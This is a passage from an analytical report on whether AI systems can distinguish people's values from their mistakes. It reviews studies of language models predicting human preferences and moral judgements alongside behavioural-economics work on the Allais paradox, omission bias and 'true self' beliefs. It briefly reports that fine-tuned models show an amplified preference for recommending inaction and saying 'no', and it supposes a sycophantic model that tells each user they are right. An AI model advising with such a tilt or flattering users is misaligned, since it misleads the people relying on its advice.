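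Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the system to act on those values. Another critic objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be just as short, yet nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's supporters answered that a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the situation and couldn't keep up with the system's reasoning, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its information.

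Most of this exchange is about motivation. The critics largely grant that a capable system would know what people want in ordinary cases. An assistant that knew the salt was a mistake and didn't care would be a serious problem, but not one caused by any difficulty in separating values from biases.

One of their arguments does apply to a model's opinions about what counts as a mistake. A critic said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A supporter replied that trainers can penalise bad values just as they penalise factual errors. The saver's next choice will correct a model that wrongly predicts she will wait for the $110, but nothing she does will correct it if it wrongly classifies her impatience as a bias. Its trainers can correct that classification only if they know the right one themselves.

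Neither side was arguing about contested cases. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, and he quotes Yudkowsky as setting aside "moral dilemmas which sorta-reasonable humans disagree about". Yudkowsky worried that an AI would kill everyone, which isn't such a dilemma. Two readers came closer to the issue. One suggested that the biggest remaining danger might be an action whose value depends on an exotic philosophical question that powerful AI would make practical. The other pointed out that people's desires are inconsistent. We could ask a model what a smarter version of a person would want, but its answer would depend on how it interpreted "smarter" in cases that have mostly never existed. For example, a smarter version of the saver would wait for the $110 if being smarter made her more patient, but whether it would is the point in dispute.

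### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model knows what people prefer. They showed pairs of life stories to about 3,000 Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story described a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death over several paragraphs. The researchers started with 28 stories that an assistant had written by November 2022, before language models were widely available, and randomly varied details such as the age at death (from 60 to 90), the household income, and whether the person had a hard time at work. This produced 21,270 different pairs, which they also gave to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They tested GPT-5.4 before anyone had published the survey results, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

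They tested GPT-5.4 in two ways, once with an immediate answer and once with time to reason first.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own or the same person's repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
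| Estimated share of pairs where it found the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time, or 68% after reasoning. GPT-5.4's answer is therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another stranger's answer.

This is partly because people answer erratically. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random with probability e and otherwise follows a true preference. The correlation between the person's two answers is then

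r = (1 − e)²

With r = 0.49, e is 0.30. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. A model that always knew the majority's preference would have a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with individual choices, so GPT-5.4 was close to the maximum. The last row of the table comes from that comparison. Its figures have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, and the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-5.4 found the majority's preference every time.

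GPT-5.4 also came close to people in how much it valued different things, measured by how much income each of the 28 basic stories was worth. People's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's immediate ones, and on average a story worth 10% more income to people was worth 10% more to GPT-5.4. The match was weaker for particular features. Compared with people, GPT-5.4's immediate answers overvalued a longer life by about 45% and undervalued avoiding hardship at work by about 31%. After reasoning, it overvalued both, by about 127% and 75% respectively, even though reasoning improved its predictions of which life people would choose.

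These impressive results count against the idea that a language model merely recognises which story sounds more cheerful, but they describe only a typical American. Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions. In an average pair, one person in five truly prefers the life that the majority rejects, and an assistant that relied on knowledge of the typical American would choose wrongly for that person.

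### Mistakes that people make twice

The formula for r treats all human error as noise, so it has no term for a mistake that a person makes the same way both times. Suppose that 100 people would all prefer life A if they thought it over, but the description of life B ends with a moving account of a peaceful death. That ending sways 80 of them to choose B, both the first time and four weeks later. The formula would then count their choice of B as a true preference. If GPT-5.4 also picked B, it would get credit for finding the majority's preference, even if the same ending had swayed it.

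The study therefore tests whether GPT-5.4 knows what people choose once their random errors have been averaged out, not whether it can separate values from biases. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet rule out that language models are reproducing "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". They suggest testing models on decisions where researchers know the best rule and people often use a cruder one. That would help with errors like the one in the Linda problem, but there is no known best rule for how impatient to be.

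The researchers found one bias, which was that the order of the two stories affected people's choices. GPT-5.4's immediate answers showed an order effect about five times as strong in the opposite direction. This is clearly a bias, since nobody wants a life because its story was printed first. The researchers had no comparable way to tell whether people give longevity the weight they think it deserves, or too little because death seems far away.

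Abdel Haq and colleagues also argue that writing may reveal people's values better than behaviour does. Temptation, impatience and inattention can all affect behaviour, whereas novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret record what people think on reflection. This is the best reason to expect language models to contain information about values that records of choices leave out. For example, a smoker may buy cigarettes as often as someone who loves smoking, yet fill a diary with plans to quit.

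Writing also gives a distorted picture of people's values, though. The man who says he cares about the poor but gives little would look generous in his diary. Treating the diary as his values and his purchases as the mistake favors what he thinks on reflection over what he does. Most people would do that for the smoker who wishes he didn't smoke, but it is less obviously right for the saver who changes her mind about waiting once the $100 is within reach.

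### Reading other people's choices

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether models can predict people's choices and whether they interpret choices as people do. The two tests gave sharply different results.

The prediction test used choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The second option is worth $6 on average, so a person who always maximised expected value would take it, but many people prefer the safe $5. Liu and colleagues had data on what people chose in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of taking the higher expected value and 0.61 with people's real choices. Those real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would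 choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

For the interpretation test, models read about someone choosing between groups of sweets. A person who takes one red sweet instead of a blue and a green one probably likes red a lot. The choice is weaker evidence if the only alternative was one blue sweet. The models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with that of people who did the same task in 2017. In a harder version, with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

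The two results fit together because people also overestimate each other's rationality. The human ranking of the sweets matched a model of almost perfectly rational choice at 0.98. Faro and Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves are. GPT-4o seems to have learned how people interpret one another better than it learned how they behave. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict other people's choices on the same gambles, so they couldn't compare human and machine predictions directly.

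The correlation of 0.97 in the sweets task gives the optimistic view some support, because it shows that a language model can learn an assumption people share about each other without anyone writing it down. But the assumption here is that people choose what they like, and the task gave the chooser no opportunity to make a mistake, so a model could score perfectly without ever recognising a bias.

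A shared assumption can also be wrong. If the neighbours of the man who watches television out of habit assume that people mostly do what they want, they will wrongly conclude that he prefers it to the gym. An assistant that interpreted him as they do would make the same error, and asking the neighbours wouldn't reveal it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating matching human expectations and matching human behaviour as separate goals, and even training a separate model for each.

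### Results from newer models

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the evidence on gambles suggests that greater ability has not by itself made models choose more like people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering consistently maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with human subjects on risky choices. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational, and training in mathematics appeared to be a key difference between them. Both papers studied the models' own choices, which may differ from the choices they predict people would make.

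Training on human behaviour can fix much of the prediction problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model retrained on psychological data. Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models, and its errors in estimating effect sizes in simulated social science experiments were 82% to 94% smaller. A model like Chiron should be less likely to expect people to maximise expected value. It learns that people often take the $5, but the data don't show whether that choice is a mistake.

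Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *CogGym*. They gave 50 models, the latest from April 2026, the same materials as the human participants in 258 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments asked for judgements about other people, such as what someone believes, who deserves the blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, or whether an action was permissible. This makes them better evidence about common judgements than the sweets example.

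In text-only experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers (R² = 0.59). When one half of the human participants was used to predict the other, R² was 0.93. In experiments with video, the figures were 0.43 and 0.92. Even within one topic, the same model could match people almost perfectly in some experiments and do little better than chance in others.

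Wu and colleagues found no sign that models differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments were also reliable. When the researchers repeated 15 of them with 521 new participants, the new average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

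Larger models did better, so the gap has probably narrowed since April. Even so, the results suggest that Liu and colleagues' 0.97 was a favourable case. Models know a lot about how people judge each other, but an assistant that relied on these models in the spring of 2026 would have departed from common judgement fairly often. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but a computer can't check judgements of blame in this way.

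### Asking a model to find the mistake

Horter and colleagues came closest to asking a language model directly to tell mistakes from preferences when they used one to judge bias. The judge failed on a few types of bias, but that may be weak evidence about current systems, since the judge in the larger test was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

How they questioned the judge matters more. They showed it two answers and asked which was more biased. This works when one answer is a known error, as when a doctor sees asthma on a patient's chart and overlooks signs of heart failure. But the judge can't answer that neither is biased and that the person just cares about different things. If we showed it the saver's two options and asked which was more biased, it would have to name one, most likely the $100. That wouldn't be evidence that her impatience was a mistake, because the wording of the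 question would have forced the choice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models treat errors of belief differently from unusual preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), four leading models from about 2024 answered sixteen questions from cognitive psychology. Their answers tended to be rational on questions about beliefs and to resemble people's answers on questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

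Many people would draw the line between values and mistakes in roughly the same place. Hardly anyone defends a mistake about probability once they understand it, but many people would defend disliking a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, even though that is an error under standard theories of rational choice. The models may have learned this distinction from human writing, or they may just have had more training on probability. To find out, researchers would have to ask models which of the human answers were mistakes and compare the replies with what people say.

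### Where people's judgements conflict

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the moral verdicts of people and ten language models on 1,618 personal dilemmas. The dilemmas came from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly and many readers give verdicts. The researchers put each dilemma to the models repeatedly and compared how often models and people called the behaviour acceptable. The rates were close where people nearly all agreed, but differed by roughly 30 percentage points where people split evenly.

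Part of that increase comes from the measure itself. Suppose a model always gives the majority's verdict. If 95% of people call an action acceptable, the model calls it acceptable 100% of the time, and the difference is 0.05. If only 55% do, the difference is 0.45. A large difference on a divisive dilemma therefore shows that the model's answers don't reflect the disagreement, without showing that the model gave the wrong verdict or lacked information about the other view.

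A model that gives every user the same verdict may still be able to estimate fairly well how many people would reject it. Wu and colleagues found that models gave nearly the same answer each time, so they also asked the models to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, the best model scored 0.10 on text experiments. Two halves of the human participants differed by 0.05 on the same scale.

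Russo and colleagues' other finding, that models appeal to a narrower range of values than people do, is harder to explain away. They sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 35% of people's mentions and 82% of models'. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of models' mentions and under 6% of people's. A model that appeals to autonomy so often might be readier than most people to treat smoking as the smoker's own business, although the study didn't test this. Other research has also found that models' moral advice favors inaction.

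The second study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), asked nine models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer. About 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, but for the models in this comparison the figure was between 0.2% and 6%. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option.

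A person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too, so consistency in a model is not a defect in itself. It becomes one when a single model advises everybody. If a thousand doctors decide for themselves, the minority's view affects some of the decisions, but it affects almost none if they all follow the same model. A sycophantic model, which tends to agree with its user, could create the opposite problem by telling each doctor they are right.

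Dickerson and colleagues trained models on a small number of human decisions. The models then matched human opinion better and expressed more indecision, though still not in quite the way people do. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values that people often mention on the topic in question, which improved the match by 64%. With methods like these, a smoker's assistant might learn that 60% of people would call the habit a mistake and 40% a choice. Researchers could check those percentages with a survey. But the assistant would still have to decide whether to buy the cigarettes, and the survey couldn't show whether it had decided correctly.

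## Where people disagree about what is a mistake

Disagreements like the one about the smoker may be rare, or may mostly concern unimportant things. The reply that the ambiguity between values and biases arises in contested cases is therefore partly a claim about how people judge one another. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this claim, though seldom with AI in mind.

### Agreement in ordinary cases

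In simple situations, people interpret each other's behavior in much the same way, as they did with the groups of sweets and the walks past the donut shop.

Some figures that seem to show agreement are weaker evidence of it. In Wu and colleagues' collection of experiments, the average answers of one half of the human participants predicted those of the other half very well. But this would happen even if only half the population thought smoking was a mistake, because about 50% of any large random group would say so, and one group's average would predict another's almost perfectly. To find out whether individuals agree, researchers have to look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

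### People who correct themselves

Another approach is to let the person who made the choice say whether it was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first offered each person rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, the rule that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. For each rule, people could have it applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves. The lotteries paid real prizes of up to $30.

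About 85% of participants adopted each of the six standard rules. Only about 10% adopted the reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in the example above, so people weren't simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. They then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

Finally, the researchers showed each person the rule next to the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

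| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same favourite when a losing option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Keep the same favourite after mixing both lotteries with a third (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better chances of a high prize (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
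| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as the better guide to what people want, because people made them with more information. This is a mild normative assumption. It gives the right answer for the tea drinker, who would put the salt back as soon as someone showed her the label. When participants in the experiment resolved a conflict, they sided with the standard rule about four times in five.

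Sticking to a choice after seeing the case against it doesn't prove that the choice expresses a value. Participants left half of their violations of dominance in place, although 90% of participants had adopted that rule and hardly anyone would argue for worse chances of winning. Some were probably tired or hadn't followed the explanation.

Independence looks different from the other rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the reversed version of independence were nearly the same, at 31% and 22%. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. If breaking independence were just a mistake, we would expect the more reflective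 people to correct it more readily. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this result only suggestive, but it is consistent with a long-standing dispute about independence.

### The Allais paradox

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose theory of rational choice included a version of independence, to make some choices. The standard form of the problem uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. People first choose between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

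| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the three amounts of money can justify both choices. Write u for the value of each amount, in millions. Preferring A to B means that

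0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

after we subtract the 0.89 u(1) that both lotteries share. Preferring D to C means exactly the opposite, after we subtract the shared 0.89 u(0). Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery someone picks from a pair, so on Savage's view they shouldn't affect the decision. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, takes the same view and calls the reversal "nonnormative".

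Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers at first. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, so he kept A and changed his second choice from D to C (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Someone who turns down a certain million and then draws ticket 1 will know that their choice lost them the money, whereas someone who wins nothing with D would probably have won nothing with C too. Suppose a woman values $1 million at 10 and $5 million at 12. If she cares only about money, B is worth 0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 12 = 10.1 to her, so she made a mistake by taking A. But if she would feel more than 10 units of regret at losing the certain million, the 1% chance of that regret brings the value of B below 10, and she was right to take A.

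An assistant choosing for her would therefore take B on one reading and A on the other. Even people who agree that she made a mistake may disagree about which choice was wrong. Savage's correction would keep A and replace D with C, whereas choosing by how she values the money would keep D and replace A with B.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether a good argument would settle the disagreement. They asked 29 people to choose in a version of Allais's problem, gave them an argument for the opposite behaviour and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate Savage's rule. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but later experimenters got much the same result with 147 people and real payments. Each participant read only the argument against their own choices.

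Before reading, 87 of the 147 participants obeyed the rule, and afterwards 86 did, but many had changed their minds. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 adopted Savage's view, while 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it adopted Allais's. At first, about half the violations were in the direction Allais had defended and half were in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. The design partly explains this shift, since participants read an argument for Allais's pattern and none for its opposite. Still, the shift suggests that reflection removes errors that nobody defends and can leave people more firmly divided about the rest.

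In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) finds that the experts also never reached agreement, and that the two sides started from incompatible ideas about what an axiom is. They all understood the mathematics, so more mathematical knowledge would not have produced agreement.

### The observer's own morals

Some disagreements about what a person wants follow the observers' own moral views. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the "true self", the part of a person that observers regard as deepest and most genuine. They found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in good behaviour than in bad, and that the observer's own values affect this judgement.

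One case concerns a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. His belief may express his values and his desire may be a temptation, or the desire may really be his and the belief may have come from other people. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues report in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* that American liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to assign the belief to it, although both groups knew the same facts about him.

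In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. In one, participants read about people who had changed and rated, on a nine-point scale, how much each change came from a true self that had been there all along.

| Change | Average rating by 414 liberals | Average rating by 218 conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian | 6.11 | 5.57 |
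| Towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious | 4.89 | 6.63 |

The effect was much larger than in the original study. The two groups differed by 1.74 points on the conservative changes but by only about half a point on the liberal ones. The liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous, and conservatives like generosity too, so the groups had less to disagree about.

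A true self is not quite the same as a reward function, but the same pattern appears in judgements closer to the report's question. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, found that moral judgements also affect what observers think a person values and whether they think the person has shown weakness of will, meaning that the planner failed.

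De Freitas and colleagues described John, a professional assassin. In one version he decides to quit, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills someone. In the other he decides to carry on, but the next day he feels that killing is wrong and looks for a different job. He acts against his considered decision each time, so under a rule that identified values with considered decisions, both versions would show the same weakness of will. But people tend to see weakness of will only when he gives in to the money.

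Many philosophers hold that a person's real values are the ones they endorse on reflection, which is also the reason for trusting a smoker's diary over the smoker's purchases. Ordinary people don't apply this rule consistently. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog discusses Pierpont, whose church taught him to disapprove of his attraction to men. Members of the public mostly say that the attraction is his real self, while most philosophers would look to his commitments. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a case that doesn't raise the moral question, in which a student named Sandra longs to study one subject but always concludes on reflection that she should study another. Most people still say that the longing reflects her real self. An assistant helping Sandra choose her courses would have to follow either her longing or her conclusion, and either choice would surprise some people.

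Lee and Feldman's participants were also divided about addiction, which might seem to be a clearer case. Of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism, 65% said the change came from the person's true self, compared with 35% of those who read about someone falling into it. Most people apparently think the sober person is the real one, but a substantial minority does not.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 551 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, though most participants outside the United States were students. In every country, people saw changes for the better as reflecting a person's true self more than changes for the worse. The same was true of Americans with a low opinion of humanity, who expected others to go back to behaving badly but still thought the bad behaviour didn't reflect who those people really were.

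This is close to Lewis's Principle of Charity, under which an interpreter should assume that Karl wants what he ought to want. The studies suggest that people do interpret each other this way. A language model could learn the principle from them and could then interpret anyone whose choices raise no moral dispute. People usually agree about what someone wants because they share this principle, but where morals are in dispute, two interpreters who apply it will reach opposite conclusions about the same man.

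### Omission bias

Suppose a disease will kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent it but kill 5. A mother refuses the vaccine because she couldn't bear to cause her own child's death. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people questions like this in 1990, and many refused vaccines that were safer than the disease. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction.

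Let w be the weight that the mother gives to a death she causes, compared with one she merely allows. She refuses the vaccine, so 5w must be greater than 10, which puts w above 2. If she would accept a vaccine that killed 4, w must be below 2.5. By varying the numbers, an observer could measure w as precisely as it liked, but it still wouldn't know whether w was part of her values or whether she valued all deaths equally and her planner exaggerated the ones she caused. The impatient saver's discount factor raises the same difficulty, but here lives depend on the answer, because vaccinating a million children would mean 500 deaths instead of 1,000.

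Many philosophers think that w should be greater than 1, because they consider the duty not to harm people stricter than the duty to save them from harm. Philippa Foot pointed out that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little of it, even though a sixth who needs all of it will die. But the doctor may not kill a healthy person and use the body to save five others. Almost everyone agrees with her that this killing would be wrong. Someone who considered all deaths equally bad, whatever caused them, would have trouble explaining why.

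But these philosophers don't have to defend the mother. The healthy person in Foot's example dies for the benefit of others, whereas the vaccine halves the risk for the child who receives it. One can take the duty not to harm very seriously and still think she is making a mistake. The term "omission bias" covers cases where nearly everyone regards the preference for inaction as a duty, cases where most informed people would call it an error, and many cases in between. An assistant that learned to judge them all the same way would get many of them wrong.

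The preference for doing nothing is stronger in language models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In some, a person's own interest conflicted with the common good, and the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. In others, where weighing costs and benefits favoured breaking a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than the people did.

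A second experiment, with 474 people, found the same preference for inaction. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Such a model might advise someone against reporting a colleague, but also advise against keeping quiet if the person asked about that instead. The researchers found both tendencies again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and traced the tendencies to that training.

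The habit of saying "no" is a mistake on anyone's view, since nobody's duties depend on how a question is phrased. The stronger preference for inaction is harder to classify. Suppose people typically act as if w were 2 and a chatbot advises them as if it were 4. The chatbot's developers should aim for 1 if w is a bias and 2 if it is a value. Both sides would want to lower the figure from 4, unless they thought most people take the duty not to harm too lightly, and they would disagree only about whether to go below 2. Developers can therefore correct part of the problem without settling whether w is a bias or a value.

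*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which human biases to remove from a model is an ethical decision, and suggests keeping the biases that work well in the world. This could be a useful test for errors about probability, but it is circular for omission bias. We can't say how well a vaccine policy has worked until we have decided whether the deaths it causes count for more than the deaths it prevents.

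The measurements call for some caution. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can change when an experimenter merely relabels "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The preference for inaction did appear in three sets of dilemmas, so a quirk of wording is a less likely explanation. But the models Cheung and colleagues name in an earlier version of their paper are GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The tendency seems to come from fine-tuning, which developers change with every release, so current models may have more of it or less.

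### The inner rational agent

For a long time most economists avoided the problem by relying on revealed preference, which Nielsen sums up in Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics* as "I choose what I prefer". Once economists accept that choices can be mistakes, they need another way to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, use "normative ambiguity" for behaviour that could reflect either a mistake or a preference.

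Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep as much of the old approach as they could. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they set aside choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. Their best-known example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps into the road in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that the visitor wanted to be hit, and knowing which way the visitor was looking is enough to see why, without a theory of the visitor's deepest values.

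They then rank options using the remaining choices. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, the method doesn't rank them.

This works well for the tea drinker, who thought the salt was sugar. It helps less with people who understand their options. The mother in the vaccine example may know all the figures, in which case the method accepts her refusal. The impatient saver understands both payments but changes her mind about which she prefers as the date approaches, so the method leaves them unranked. Bernheim and Rangel are right not to invent an answer, but an assistant still has to decide what to do with the money.

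The first step also requires more judgement than the London example suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as misunderstanding. The mother may be able to repeat the figures without any real sense of how small they are, and a smoker may know that cigarettes kill without quite believing that they will kill him. The method will classify both choices as mistakes if the economist counts these as misunderstandings, but not if the economist requires only that people know the facts.

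Other economists are more ambitious and try to work out what a person would choose with complete attention, information and self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They think it assumes that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. On this view, removing the distortions would reveal the person's true preferences. They see no reason in psychology to believe such an agent exists.

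"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Suppose he has a perfect memory, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. He may still feel more like eating whatever he sees first. He hasn't miscalculated anything, and he may have no plan to eat fruit that the cake could tempt him to abandon. Better reasoning doesn't tell him which to want, so there may be no hidden preference between cake and fruit to discover.

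Nielsen and Rehbeck's results partly answer this. People care about being consistent, and they often correct a choice when they see that it breaks their own rule. But they can want to be consistent without having a consistent set of underlying preferences. The Allais experiments favour Infante and colleagues more clearly. If there were one rational agent inside each participant, we would expect careful argument to bring people closer to it. Instead, argument moved about as many people towards Savage's view as away from it.

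Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour can't identify the right decomposition. If Infante and colleagues are right, in some cases there is no right decomposition to identify. Regret is then undefined, because there is no correct reward function to measure it against. We could still object that a cafeteria that puts the cake in front takes advantage of its customers or ignores their health, but not that it misreads their preferences. An assistant can't get the customer's preference wrong in such a case, but the worry is that it decides what he will want by arranging the display.

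### Whether disagreement follows the stakes

People clearly disagree about whether some things are mistakes, but the evidence is poor for the stronger claim that they disagree most when the stakes are highest.

Many disagreements about what is a mistake have low stakes. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment earned about $14 each, and they still differed over whether violating the independence axiom was an error. Sandra's choice of subject will affect her life, but it won't endanger anyone.

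People also agree about many matters of life and death. Everyone thinks the visitor to London made a mistake, and would say the same of a patient who misreads a label and takes ten times the right dose, a driver who falls asleep, or someone who drinks bleach from a lemonade bottle. Philosophers rarely discuss these cases because they are so clear, and this may make contested decisions seem to be a larger share of important decisions than they are.

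Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate changes in a person from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good). A change towards terrorism averaged −83, a police officer's change for the worse −84, and a change into alcoholism −51. Ratings for alcoholism also varied more, partly because ratings near the end of the scale have less room to vary. Even so, participants condemned the gravest changes almost unanimously and agreed less about alcoholism, which mainly harms the drinker and people close to them.

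People who agree about what is bad can still disagree about what a person wants. Of those who read about the change towards terrorism, one of the most serious items in the study, 46% said that it came from the person's true self and 51% from the surface self, meaning things learned from other people. But the case fails the action test, because this disagreement makes little difference to what an assistant should do. Hardly anyone thinks it should help a terrorist, however sincere.

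A case has to combine high stakes with disagreement that would change what the assistant does. The table gives some examples.

| | Most informed people agree | Informed people disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little at stake | Salt in the tea | Breaking independence for a $30 prize |
| Much at stake | Stepping in front of a car after looking the wrong way | How the man who condemns his own desire for men should live |

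All four boxes contain examples, so neither high stakes nor disagreement implies the other. But examples can't show how common each combination is. To learn that, researchers would have to draw decisions at random from people's lives, have one group rate how much was at stake, and ask another group whether each decision was a mistake. None of the experiments described here did this. Their designers chose the cases, often because they expected people to disagree about them.

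Disagreements about what is a mistake can matter most in large decisions even if people disagree about those less often than about small ones. Suppose that in a year an assistant makes 1,000 small decisions for someone, each worth $1, and ten large ones, each worth $10,000. If people dispute 5% of each kind, the disputed decisions will be worth, on average, $50 among the small ones and $5,000 among the large ones. If disagreement were five times rarer among the large decisions, they would still account for $1,000 of the disputed value, or about 95% of it. The amounts are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever decisions vary much more in importance than in how often people disagree about them.

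Some of these disputes have a settled rule about who decides, which reduces the problem further. Doctors may be convinced that a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is making a fatal mistake. But in many countries the law lets a competent adult refuse, and many of those doctors support the law. They disagree with the patient about whether the choice is right but agree that it is the patient's to make. An assistant could follow the same rule without deciding whether the refusal came from the patient's values or from an error.

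Such a rule requires an explicit decision that someone can leave to the person. It works for a transfusion because the doctor has to ask the patient. It helps less when an assistant chooses which treatments to mention first, since the patient, like the customer in the cafeteria, may want whichever option comes first.

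## What happens in deployed systems that learn from behaviour

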